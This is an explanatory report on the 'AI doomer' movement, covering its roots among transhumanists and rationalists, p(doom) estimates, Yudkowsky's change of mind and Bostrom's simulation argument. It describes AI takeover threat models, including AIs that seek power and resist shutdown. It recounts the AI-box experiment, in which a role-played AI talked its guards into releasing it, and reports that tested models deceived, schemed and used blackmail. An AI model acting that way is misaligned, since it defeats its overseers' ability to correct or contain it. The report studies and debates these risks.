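# The "AI doomer" movement and its ties to transhumanists, rationalists and the simulation hypothesis

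## Who is called an AI doomer, and which communities are involved

"AI doomer" is a label for someone who thinks advanced artificial intelligence is likely to kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humanity. Critics also use it more loosely, for almost anyone who considers such a catastrophe a real possibility. That wider group includes scientists who helped create the technology, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and people who build it now. Evan Hubinger leads work at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers or humanity intend. In 2026 he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

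People who share the worry see a warning from those who understand the machines, while many others see a subculture talking about the end of the world. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the blogger Alex Wennerberg (2026) describes a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, where the audience laughed when he asked why activists against extinction and protesters against data centres have so little to do with each other. Ruby Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the warnings more interesting as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties" than relevant to policy. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the AI industry imposes the story on the public. Ball's explanation doesn't require anyone to believe the story, whereas Thelot's treats it as an old anxiety that would exist without marketing. Wennerberg takes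 the researchers who give these warnings to be sincere.

### The label

Opponents coined the word "doomer". Ben Landau-Taylor, a critic of the movement, describes the names that people worried about AI tried first in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025). They called their cause "AI safety" until campaigners against biased chatbots and misinformation took up the phrase, and the same then happened to "AI alignment". Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Landau-Taylor calls the father of the movement, next proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism". Other causes could not take up that name, but few people wanted to use it, and "doomer" became the common label.

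People seldom use "AI doomer" as a friendly term. The technology site Techdirt filed *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, its complaint about alarmist press coverage, under the "don't-be-a-doomer dept". David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people in the field in late 2025 and judged that many would rather call themselves advocates of AI safety, in an article partly reprinted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. But some have adopted the word. Liron Shapira, for example, refers to AI doomers as "we" on the podcast *Doom Debates!*

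*Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from inside the community that the label turns an estimate into an identity, which makes it harder for people to change their minds. The writer had assumed that a doomer was someone who thinks catastrophe is at least 80% likely, but people at a party gave several other definitions. The post suggests "AI pessimist" for those who expect a bad outcome and "AI concerned" for those who think one is possible enough to worry about. However, "AI pessimist" is also a problematic term, because it fits the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who attacks the extinction warning as strongly as she attacks the AI companies.

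### p(doom), and three positions under one word

People in these circles state their worry as p(doom), short for "probability of doom". It is a person's own estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The term seems to come from a 2009 comment on the rationalist forum LessWrong, and it reached newspapers in 2023.

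AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* compares such an estimate to a sports bet. If you think a team has a 20% chance of winning, you should be willing to bet against it at 4 to 1, risking $4 to gain $1, because you would expect to break even (0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $4 = 0). You can make that estimate even if the two teams have never met, and people likewise estimate p(doom) without counting past extinctions. A number is useful because ordinary words hide large disagreements. For example, Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and then gave her p(doom) as about 15%.

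Numbers also obscure disagreements, because people estimate the chance of different outcomes over different periods. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger prominent among the rationalists, has put the chance that AI extinguishes humanity at between one in five and one in three, without setting a date. Hubinger's figure covers ten years. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whom Wennerberg also quotes, gives about 20% for a single year, but he counts any disaster from misaligned AI that stops you from living normally, including a major war that you survive. These figures therefore cannot be ranked together. Isaac King adds in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that the term has become a shibboleth, which members of the subculture use to recognise each other and outsiders use to identify people to mock.

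Three positions are worth keeping apart, because a reply to one often misses the others.

*Near-certainty.* *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, another forum post, reports that people in this camp often put the probability of doom above 95%, and names Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Connor Leahy as representatives. They think humanity will go extinct if companies use anything like present methods to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. They don't consider this outcome inevitable, and they want companies to stop trying to build it. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* describes the belief that nothing can help as uncommon among people worried about AI.

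Alexander and Hubinger, along with many researchers and some heads of AI companies, see a serious chance of an AI catastrophe. They may well expect things to go right but still consider the risk unacceptable for a technology that nobody is forced to build this year.

General concern for AI safety includes many risks that have nothing to do with extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), covers cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass unemployment and the erosion of shared facts, as well as machines that escape control. It uses "catastrophic" only for harm to roughly a tenth of the world's people from which civilisation could recover, and "existential" only for harm from which it could not. A person can work on the lesser harms and still think doom far-fetched. Pinker, a sceptic, also insists that AI safety is different from AI doom.

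Rob Bensinger has tried to replace the single word "doomer" with bands based on a person's estimate of the probability of doom from AI. AISafety.info lists them as "AGI risk fractionalist" below 2%, "AGI-wary" up to about 20%, "AGI-alarmed" up to about 80%, and "AGI-grim" above that. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do whatever a human mind can.) The bands have not caught on, but they show how far Yudkowsky's estimate is from those of other people called doomers. Showing that 95% is absurd does not refute an estimate of 10%, which is still a higher risk than most people would accept to board an aeroplane.

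### The argument in four steps

The movement has no agreed text. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a hostile review by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), describes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, as the closest thing to one. The core argument is still fairly consistent across authors.

1. AI will become more capable than people. Computers already surpass us at some tasks, and companies are working to extend the list to all of them. Humans outcompeted mastodons and Neanderthals by being cleverer, and something cleverer could do the same to humans.
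2. High intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Skill at reaching an end is a different thing from the choice of end, so a machine could be brilliant and care nothing for us. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, named this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Most goals reward gaining resources and resisting shutdown. Whatever an AI is trying to do, it can do more of it with more computers, money and energy, and none of it once someone has switched it off. The name for this is instrumental convergence.
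4. No one knows how to set an AI's goals reliably. Developers train a system and then look at how it behaves. They do not write its aims into it line by line.

Together, these describe a machine that is stronger than its makers, has aims they did not choose, and has a reason to keep them from interfering. Even if it hated no one, people would die as a side effect of its actions, much as animals do when a builder clears a wood.

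In his long essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts much of this argument but criticizes how confidently people assert it. He explains the third step in more detail. If a company trains a model on a wide variety of tasks, and gaining power helps with nearly all of them, the model may come to seek power for its own sake, or may reason that it should gain power whenever someone gives it a task. Amodei objects that people who make this argument mistake a loose account of incentives for a proof. He argues that it assumes a machine fixed on one narrow goal, whereas real models pick up a mix of humanlike motives from the human writing companies train them on.

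The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, says it is a straw man to claim that the doomers' argument depends on an AI having a single goal, and he passes on Yudkowsky's answer. The familiar example of an AI that wants only paperclips uses one goal because that is easy to explain. An AI could instead score two points for each expected paperclip, three for each staple and 1,000 for each giant mechanical clock. Extra steel and electricity would still raise its total, and a shutdown would still stop it from scoring more, so the number of goals makes no difference. This seems right, but it answers only half of the objection, because Amodei also doubts that models pursue their goals in a single-minded and calculating way. Mowshowitz replies that present models are muddled because of their limitations, and that this will fade as they improve. His reply is a forecast based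 on what an ideally effective agent would do, whereas Amodei extrapolates from the systems his company trains.

Amodei is closer to the pessimists than the exchange suggests, and holds what he calls a more moderate version of their view. He writes that models develop many strange behaviours, and that in testing they have deceived, schemed and resorted to blackmail. He expects some strange behaviours to be persistent and coherent, and some of those to be destructive. In his view, this could lead to disaster in a powerful enough system, even without a law that all minds seek power. But he denies that anyone can show from first principles that disaster is inevitable or even probable. Landau-Taylor is further from the pessimists, and rates the premises of their argument from "pretty likely but not proven" to "very unlikely but not disproven".

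The four steps don't mention immortality, simulated worlds or the colonisation of space. They also don't set a date, though many who accept them expect superintelligence soon. Shapira includes "soon" in his statement of the case in *Will AI actually destroy humanity* (2026), while the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell told Lovely that the case "isn't about imminence".

### The communities

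According to AISafety.info, many doomers are optimistic about technology in general but not about AI. This fits with the worry's origins, which were partly among transhumanists, who were enthusiastic about technology.

Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome human constraints such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Later transhumanists took up cryonics (freezing the legally dead in the hope of reviving them) and mind uploading (the proposed copying of a human mind into a computer). The Extropians, a libertarian group active from the late 1980s, were the first organised transhumanists. In the 1990s they were among the few people who seriously discussed AI, uploading and life on many planets.

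In this report, "rationalists" means the community around LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to help people notice and correct errors in their reasoning. Effective altruism developed alongside this community. It uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and many of its followers give to global health charities and never think about AI. Longtermism came out of effective altruism. Its best-known advocate, the philosopher William MacAskill, holds that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. On this view, because billions of people may live after us, even a small chance that AI prevents them from existing is urgent. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect in 2024, reports that MacAskill would rank this risk with climate change.

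The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a computer simulation. People who take it seriously are hardly a community. No organisation brings them together, and their main link is familiarity with Bostrom's simulation argument, which concludes that at least one of three propositions, including the hypothesis, is true.

These groups overlap but are not identical. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group most of them together under the name TESCREAL. Members, however, tend to notice the disagreements. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan describes parties where half the guests think the other half is driving humanity extinct.

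Yudkowsky and Bostrom appear in almost all of these communities. Yudkowsky is self-taught and founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2000 he still wrote that the singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world beyond prediction, was good and that people should help bring it about. He remains a transhumanist, and Brennan calls him one of the most "anti-death" people they have ever met. Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, published the simulation argument in 2003 and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the AI argument to a wide readership. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism, from 2005 until the university closed the institute in 2024.

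### People, premises and institutions

The claim that warnings about AI grew out of transhumanism or the simulation hypothesis may be about people, premises or institutions, and each version of the claim needs its own evidence.

Personal ties are the easiest to find. Book and Sword's *The Social and Intellectual Context of AI Doomerism*, a historian's 2023 blog post, notes that Bostrom, Alexander, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel are no more than one degree of separation from one another. Such ties affect how many independent opinions there are. If ten people all learned their alarm from the same friend, they hold fewer than ten independent opinions.

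People in these communities often know each other, but that doesn't mean their arguments share premises. Bostrom wrote both the simulation argument and *Superintelligence*, but the simulation argument assumes that a computer could host conscious minds, while the four-step argument requires only a machine that is good at getting things done. A reader can therefore reject either argument and still accept the other. People can also come to the four-step argument from outside these communities. Hinton came to accept much of it after a career in universities and at Google, without being involved with the Extropians or LessWrong.

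Institutional ties through money, jobs and offices show who had influence and what incentives they faced, but they are a poor guide to what people believed. Thiel gave money to Yudkowsky's institute, met a founder of the AI company DeepMind at one of the institute's events and, according to Landau-Taylor, became DeepMind's first investor. He thus funded both warnings about superintelligence and an attempt to build it.

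Critics disagree about how much the movement's social background should count in judging its claims. The Book and Sword post argues that anyone who judges the ideas without knowing the circle they came from will miss essential context. Landau-Taylor compares the doomers with the early Christians and the Marxists, but grants that such patterns have no direct bearing on whether a given prophecy is true. These views are compatible, because the fact that a claim's supporters all know one another is a good reason to look for outside checks but isn't evidence that the claim is false.

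## The Extropians and the Singularity Institute: how enthusiasts for superintelligence came to fear it

People worried that machines might replace humanity long before anyone founded a transhumanist group. By 1965, an English novelist and three mathematicians had written down much of the four-step argument, so the worry cannot have started in the communities that critics now blame for it. Those communities contributed later, and they began as enthusiasts for superintelligence.

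### Warnings before transhumanism

In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines". He argued that machines were developing far faster than animals ever had, and that people were helping them by building and tending them. He concluded that humans were creating their own successors and called for a war to the death on every machine. Yet he didn't expect the successors to be cruel. He thought they would keep people as we keep horses and dogs, and perhaps treat them rather well. Butler's letter contains the first of the four steps, that machines will overtake us, but none of the others.

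Alan Turing cited Butler in a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He reasoned that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, but didn't explain why they would use it badly.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, came closer to an explanation in a 1960 article in *Science*. He wrote that if a machine acts too quickly for us to interfere, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. He compared such machines to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a couple their wish for £200 as compensation for their son's death. The danger in the story is obedience to a badly chosen wish. Wiener's warning covers most of the second step and part of the fourth.

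I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in 1965 that machine intelligence could increase rapidly. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument in three steps, summarized in the LessWrong post *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*. He argued that there will be human-level AI, that this will lead to AI above human level, and that this in turn will lead to AI far above human level. Each step holds only if nothing, such as a war or a ban, prevents it.

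Good thought humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. He changed his mind in old age. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that "survival" in his opening sentence should probably read "extinction".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularized the word "singularity". His list of his writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gives a 1983 column in *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject. In 1993 he presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA symposium. In it he quotes a recollection of John von Neumann speaking in the 1950s of a coming "singularity" in history beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vinge forecast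 that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He counted physical extinction among the possible outcomes. He doubted that anyone could keep such a mind confined, and thought competition would drive countries and companies to build it even if all of them saw the danger.

"Singularity" has since meant several things. *FAI FAQ draft*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes an intelligence explosion (Good's idea) from an event horizon past which nobody can predict the future (Vinge's) and from a general acceleration of technology. Only the explosion matters much to the four-step argument. The third step, instrumental convergence, is the hardest to find in these older texts.

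### The Extropians

In 1988 Max More, a British philosophy student in California, and his fellow student Tom Bell started a magazine called *Extropy*. They used the word as the opposite of entropy, to mean intelligence, order and the capacity to grow. More had changed his surname from O'Connor to express the same ambition to grow. His 1990 essay "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy" gave "transhumanism" roughly its present meaning and presented it as a philosophy that could give life purpose, as religions do, without gods or faith. More also wrote the Extropian Principles, which he revised through the decade. In early versions he advocated boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and "spontaneous order", the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek's term for coordination that nobody plans.

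The libertarian part outlived the group. *Superlative Summary* (2007), from a blog hostile to transhumanism, includes a complaint about "libertarian and Objectivist dogmatism" among transhumanists, which the writer attributes to the Extropians' historical role. A sympathiser replying there agrees that such ideologues were common. (Objectivism is Ayn Rand's philosophy of self-interest.)

The Extropians discussed most of the relevant ideas on their mailing list, which opened in 1991, and in their magazine, *Extropy*. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote for the magazine. His book *Mind Children* (1988) had described mind uploading as surgery in which a robot scans a patient's brain layer by layer and replaces each layer with a simulation until the mind is running in a computer. In 1994 the magazine published "If Uploads Come First" by the economist Robin Hanson, who concluded that if a skilled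 worker could copy herself cheaply, wages would fall towards the cost of running the copy. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford, were also regulars.

Cryonics was part of the same plan. A person who expects medicine to defeat death in fifty years but has only thirty left has a reason to be frozen. Max More later ran Alcor, the American cryonics company, and Bostrom is a customer, according to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, by Torres, a critic of all these groups. Most Extropians also welcomed AI, because a mind cleverer than ours might solve ageing, uploading and revival much sooner than we could.

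Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make the subject respectable in universities. Pearce's own cause was abolishing suffering through biotechnology, which had little to do with free markets. The association, now called Humanity+, started a peer-reviewed journal and issued a Transhumanist Declaration. In the declaration, it predicted that technology would remove the limits on human and artificial intellects, and it supported the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial ones. Bostrom's academic work led him to study existential risks, and his 2002 paper on them included a badly programmed superintelligence.

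### Yudkowsky's case for haste

Yudkowsky came to the list as a teenager who distrusted warnings about technology. At nine he had read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to predictions of famine and exhausted resources. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls growing up seeing scientists and engineers on one side and the opponents of vaccination and steam engines on the other. He assumed that anyone who said technology has risks as well as benefits either wanted easy applause or secretly hoped to regulate it out of existence.

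In 1996 Yudkowsky borrowed Vinge's novella *True Names* from a library. When he read a sentence about the point where extrapolation breaks down, he thought that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend his life, according to *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 message to the Extropians' list. At 17, he announced his essay "Staring Into the Singularity" to the Extropians and gave its "Interim Meaning of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites*). The announcement is better evidence of his beliefs at the time than the essay is, because the earliest copy of the essay that a commenter on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find dates from a revision in 2000.

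Yudkowsky had an argument for hurrying to build superintelligence, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He reasoned that either life has a meaning or it doesn't, and if it doesn't, every outcome is worth zero. If p is the probability that life has a meaning, the expected value of any plan is p × (its value if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0. The second term is always zero, so people should act as though life has meaning. Humans have failed to find that meaning in thousands of years of argument, so they should build something clever enough to find it for them. He thought the machine would wipe out humanity only if doing so was right, or if nothing was right, in which case no one could object. He told other Extropians that he would accept humanity's extermination if a superintelligence judged it correct.

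The algebra is fine, and it would work just as well if every outcome were worth 100 instead of zero, since equal values cancel out of the comparison. The mistake was to assume that a reason able to compel any mind is the same thing as what humans mean by "right". Yudkowsky says he never noticed making this assumption. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he remembers someone objecting that intelligence has nothing to do with being good. He disagreed because he had worked out his own ethics by thinking, and because nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence would bring "supermorality".

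In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed to develop a "seed AI", a program less clever than a human but able to redesign itself, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. Volunteers would write its core as open-source software, a new industry would extend it, and a non-profit institute would coordinate the work. The plan already included a risk of human extinction, but from nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules, which Yudkowsky expected someone to turn into a weapon. He saw AI as the way to escape that danger. "To win, we need to create an AI," he wrote, and to avoid losing, "we need to outrace nanotechnology." He also advised supporters to be ready to evade regulation if they could not defeat it, and predicted that opponents would accuse them of plotting to end humanity whether or not they admitted it.

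Some on the list were already frightened. In March 1999 a member who wrote as "den Otter" suggested a spacecraft, or a small colony on Mars, where people could wait out the danger for ten years or so. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, answered that the chance of some humans transcending while others died was effectively zero: "We're all in this together." He still believes that humans will share the same fate, but he no longer finds it reassuring.

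The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence opened in July 2000, with the entrepreneur Brian Atkins as its first funder. Its purpose was to build superintelligence, whose development it now campaigns to stop under the name MIRI.

### SL4 and its shock levels

Yudkowsky also wanted a place to talk to people who didn't need persuading. In 1999 he published a scale of "future shock levels", which sorts people by the most extreme technology they can contemplate calmly. Level 0 is the ordinary technology of the day. Level 1 includes virtual reality and living to a hundred. Level 2 includes medical immortality and interplanetary travel, which he thought science-fiction readers could handle. Level 3, where he placed the Extropians, includes nanotechnology, uploading and human-level AI. Level 4 is the singularity and the end of life as we know it. He advised never explaining an idea more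 than one level above the listener's, because it would frighten them or sound absurd.

The SL4 mailing list took its name from the top of this scale. Accounts disagree on whether the list began in 1999 or 2001, and the earlier date may be that of the scale instead. *The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky was still editing in April 2001, sends interested readers to a "Singularitarian mailing list". This is weak evidence for the later date, since he left much obsolete text in the document.

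Because the list admitted only people past a certain level of shock, it was likely to have rigorous discussions and few sceptics. In 2002 Yudkowsky used it to recruit for his AI-box experiment, a test of whether people could keep a dangerous AI safely confined. He played the AI over a text chat, another person played the guard, and in the first two trials he talked the guard into letting him out. He kept the transcripts secret, so there is very little evidence of why the two guards, both subscribers to the list, gave in.

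### The premise that gave way

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of blog posts in 2008. It began in 2000, when he noticed a gap in his argument. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Under his own theory, nobody's preferences would matter in a meaningless world. But people who wanted to live would have reason to back a rival project that respected their wish, and this would cause a fight over the singularity even if life did have meaning. Atkins, who was funding the institute, presumably wanted to live too. Yudkowsky wasn't yet afraid of AI, but to close the gap he began to work out how to write a fallback morality into a machine.

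*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which is nearly as long as a book, defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, however far it advances beyond us. The design could not rely on the AI staying stupid, believing falsehoods or remaining confined. Yudkowsky wrote that the stakes were "simply, the future of humanity". He cited Bostrom's work on existential risks, which ranks badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven ways humanity could suddenly go extinct. He also discussed a sceptic's example of an AI that turns the solar system into computing equipment to solve a mathematical problem and kills everyone in the process. He argued that everyone who hears the example knows the behaviour is unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood human judgement would know it too.

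He still wanted AI built quickly. He rejected regulation and the abandonment of AI research, arguing that people who refuse every existential risk may end up with a larger one. For example, someone who finds all such risks equally unacceptable may prefer a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk to the certainty of facing a 20% risk, because the first option offers a 5% chance of escaping altogether. But that option carries about an 86% chance of disaster (0.95 × 0.90). He also argued that AI should come before nanotechnology, because safe AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI. He expected that making the AI friendly would take at most a tenth of the programming hours needed for the rest of it.

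In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky is harsh about this period. He says he treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the unlikely case that life was meaningless, and still meant to start coding as soon as the money arrived. The 2001 text shows more concern than this account suggests, because it treats failure as a main danger of the whole enterprise. In both, though, the danger had not changed what he intended to do.

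By late 2002, Yudkowsky had come to think of intelligence as a process that steers the world towards a target, and to think that humans would survive only a small fraction of the possible targets. Looking back at his 1997 proposals, he saw that, so far as they made sense at all, they would have killed everyone. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he writes that he had never really believed "Nature was allowed to kill me". He had assumed that if humanity survived long enough to build a superintelligence, the superintelligence would be too clever to go wrong.

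His reasoning before and after can be set out in four steps:

1. People can build a mind far more intelligent than their own, and may do so within decades. He kept this premise.
2. Such a mind will improve itself and then decide what becomes of the world. He kept this too.
3. A sufficiently intelligent mind will discover what is right and do it. He gave this up for what Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis, which meant that good goals would have to come from the machine's makers.
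4. Therefore build it as fast as possible. Without the third premise this no longer follows, and his new rule was not to proceed until he knew the ground was safe.

He therefore remained as sure as ever of the power of intelligence. He wrote in 2008 that the part about intelligence being "the lever that lifts worlds" was the same as before. He warns that his memory of the 1997 argument may be unreliable, but the messages and plans he published at the time support his general account.

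Yudkowsky deserves some credit for reversing himself on something this important, but he had tested the premise he dropped far more severely than those he kept. Sandberg, surveying models of technological speed-up in 2010, found a "notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur", which *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes with approval. The forecasts were also poor. Torres, in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, lists a singularity in 2021 (soon moved to 2025), death by nanotechnology by 2010, and a superintelligence from the institute's own team in about 2008 or 2010. *The Plan to Singularity* is more careful than that list, at least about its own dates. It calls 2010 a probable deadline for beating worse technologies, "not the most likely date", and allows that progress might be slower. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI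 Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, began as an argument that an overconfident belief about technology had guided each stage of his career. It ended up only drawing attention to the bad examples, because it was not certain that these had been his main beliefs. The examples are a fair reason to discount Yudkowsky's dates, but a weaker reason to discount the claim that a clever machine need not be kind.

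People who wanted to build AI objected to the new rule at once. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, commented on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) that anyone who tries to solve friendliness without a concrete design for an AI will probably miss important things, and will take so long that somebody else gets there first. Yudkowsky replied that "do the right thing" is the AI itself, not a module that you can add to it. Legg's prediction about the race has held up well, since companies, rather than MIRI, built today's leading systems.

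### What transhumanism added

Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good wrote their warnings and went back to other work, but the transhumanists treated superintelligence as a project for their own lifetimes. They paid Yudkowsky to think about it full time, which is how he found the flaw in his theory. Finding it took someone who badly wanted to build a superintelligence and had to say what he would put in it. Yudkowsky says his reasons for investigating machine morality didn't matter, only that doing so forced him to work out the details.

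*The Plan to Singularity* defines failure as the destruction of all intelligent life in the solar system, "thus permanently preventing the Singularity", which makes the loss of a glorious future part of what is wrong with extinction. Torres considers this loss central, and argues that doomers fear AI because it might deprive them of their utopia. This explanation fits the 1999 plan better than Yudkowsky's regret in 2002. He describes the thud of six billion bodies as what finally became real to him, and people with no interest in a utopian future can object to those deaths too.

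The movement also inherited a less welcome habit of treating the danger as an engineering problem. The ecologist Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, traces to *Creating Friendly AI* the assumption that the first superintelligences will be either hostile or friendly, depending on the goals their programmers give them. He objects that this leaves out the economy in which people build them. His thought experiment assumes that the technical problem is solved and that firms use superintelligent systems that faithfully pursue growth. Competition rewards whichever firm keeps the most of its earnings, so wages and dividends both tend towards the minimum, and eventually even the rich are no safer than anyone else. Wiener had at least asked whether we would want the results we asked for, but *Creating Friendly AI*, published in 2001, says much more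 about how to make a machine benevolent than about who would own it.

### Transhumanists who were not afraid

Many transhumanists heard the new argument and rejected it, for different reasons. Moravec accepted that robots would displace us and didn't mind, since he regarded them as our children. Max More doubted the sudden leap, arguing in a 1998 symposium on Vinge's essay that a superintelligence would still have to work through slow human institutions and markets. In 2004 he proposed a "Proactionary Principle" against precautionary limits on new technology. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the singularity, expected people to merge with their machines. Pueyo notes that Kurzweil also thought an open free market gave the best chance that AI would share human interests.

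Hanson gave the most sustained reply. In 2008 he, Yudkowsky and colleagues debated on a shared blog whether one AI could rapidly overtake the rest of the world, which they nicknamed "foom". Hanson argued that earlier jumps in growth, such as those from farming and industry, drew on many small innovations that spread between competitors, and he expected no single project to capture most of the gains. He also thought uploaded humans might well come before AI built from scratch. Yudkowsky answered that history has no good precedent for a mind that rewrites itself. If Hanson is right, people would have time to notice and correct a badly designed machine, so their disagreement concerns the second premise, which Yudkowsky had never given up.

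Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" and later led Humanity+, praised *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 as the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in years. He later served as the Singularity Institute's director of research. In 2010 he published an essay titled "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". He agreed that advanced AI could be dangerous. But he said he had asked his colleagues for a rigorous argument that it would very probably kill everyone unless someone first proved it safe, and nobody had been able to show him one.

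## Bostrom's simulation argument and what it has to do with AI risk

In 2001, the year Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, Bostrom circulated a draft about whether we live in a computer simulation. He was a lecturer at Yale, and his doctorate was partly on what you can infer from being one observer among many. For a couple of years he had described a loose version of the idea to colleagues over coffee at conferences, and they would call it interesting and change the subject. Bostrom (2025) recalls in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that while walking to the gym he saw how to make it rigorous.

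The argument came out of the Extropians' circle, but Bostrom aimed it at something many of these fellow transhumanists took for granted. In the abstract of the 2001 draft, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, he attacked the "transhumanist dogma" that we have a significant chance of becoming posthumans who simulate their ancestors. He argued that this is false unless we already live in such a simulation. (Posthumans are beings whose abilities far exceed those of present humans.) He cited the Transhumanist FAQ, which he had helped to write, and thanked Yudkowsky, Hanson and Hal Finney, another Extropian. The version published in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2003 kept the thanks but replaced "transhumanist dogma" with "belief" in the abstract.

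### How the argument works

Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003) starts from the assumption of substrate-independence, which holds that conscious experience depends on the right kind of computation, not on the material that carries it out. His argument needs only a modest version of this assumption, that a computer would have experiences if it copied a brain's processes in enough detail, perhaps down to single synapses. He doesn't need to assume that every program that behaves like a person is conscious.

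He then estimates the computing power required. Moravec, extrapolating from the retina, put the human brain at 10^14 operations per second. An estimate based on the number of synapses and how often they fire is as high as 10^17. Bostrom assumes that 100 billion people have lived for an average of 50 years, at 30 million seconds a year. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 10^34 to 10^37 operations for all human thought so far. (Bostrom's printed range is about ten times lower, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second, so it could rerun the mental history of humanity in a small fraction of a second.

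The rest of the world would take much less computing power, because the simulators would need to supply only what people notice. They could leave out the inside of the Earth, simulate distant galaxies in little detail, and fill in the view through a microscope when somebody looks. If anyone spotted a mistake, the simulators could edit that person's memory or rewind the simulation a few seconds.

Bostrom calls a simulation of a civilisation's whole mental history an ancestor-simulation. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in one is:

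f_sim = (f_p × f_I × N_I) / (f_p × f_I × N_I + 1)

- f_p is the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to become posthuman.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that want to run ancestor-simulations and can.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that each of those civilisations runs.

The product of the three is the average number of simulated histories for each real one, and the 1 stands for the real history. The number of people per history cancels out because Bostrom assumes it is the same in simulated and real histories.

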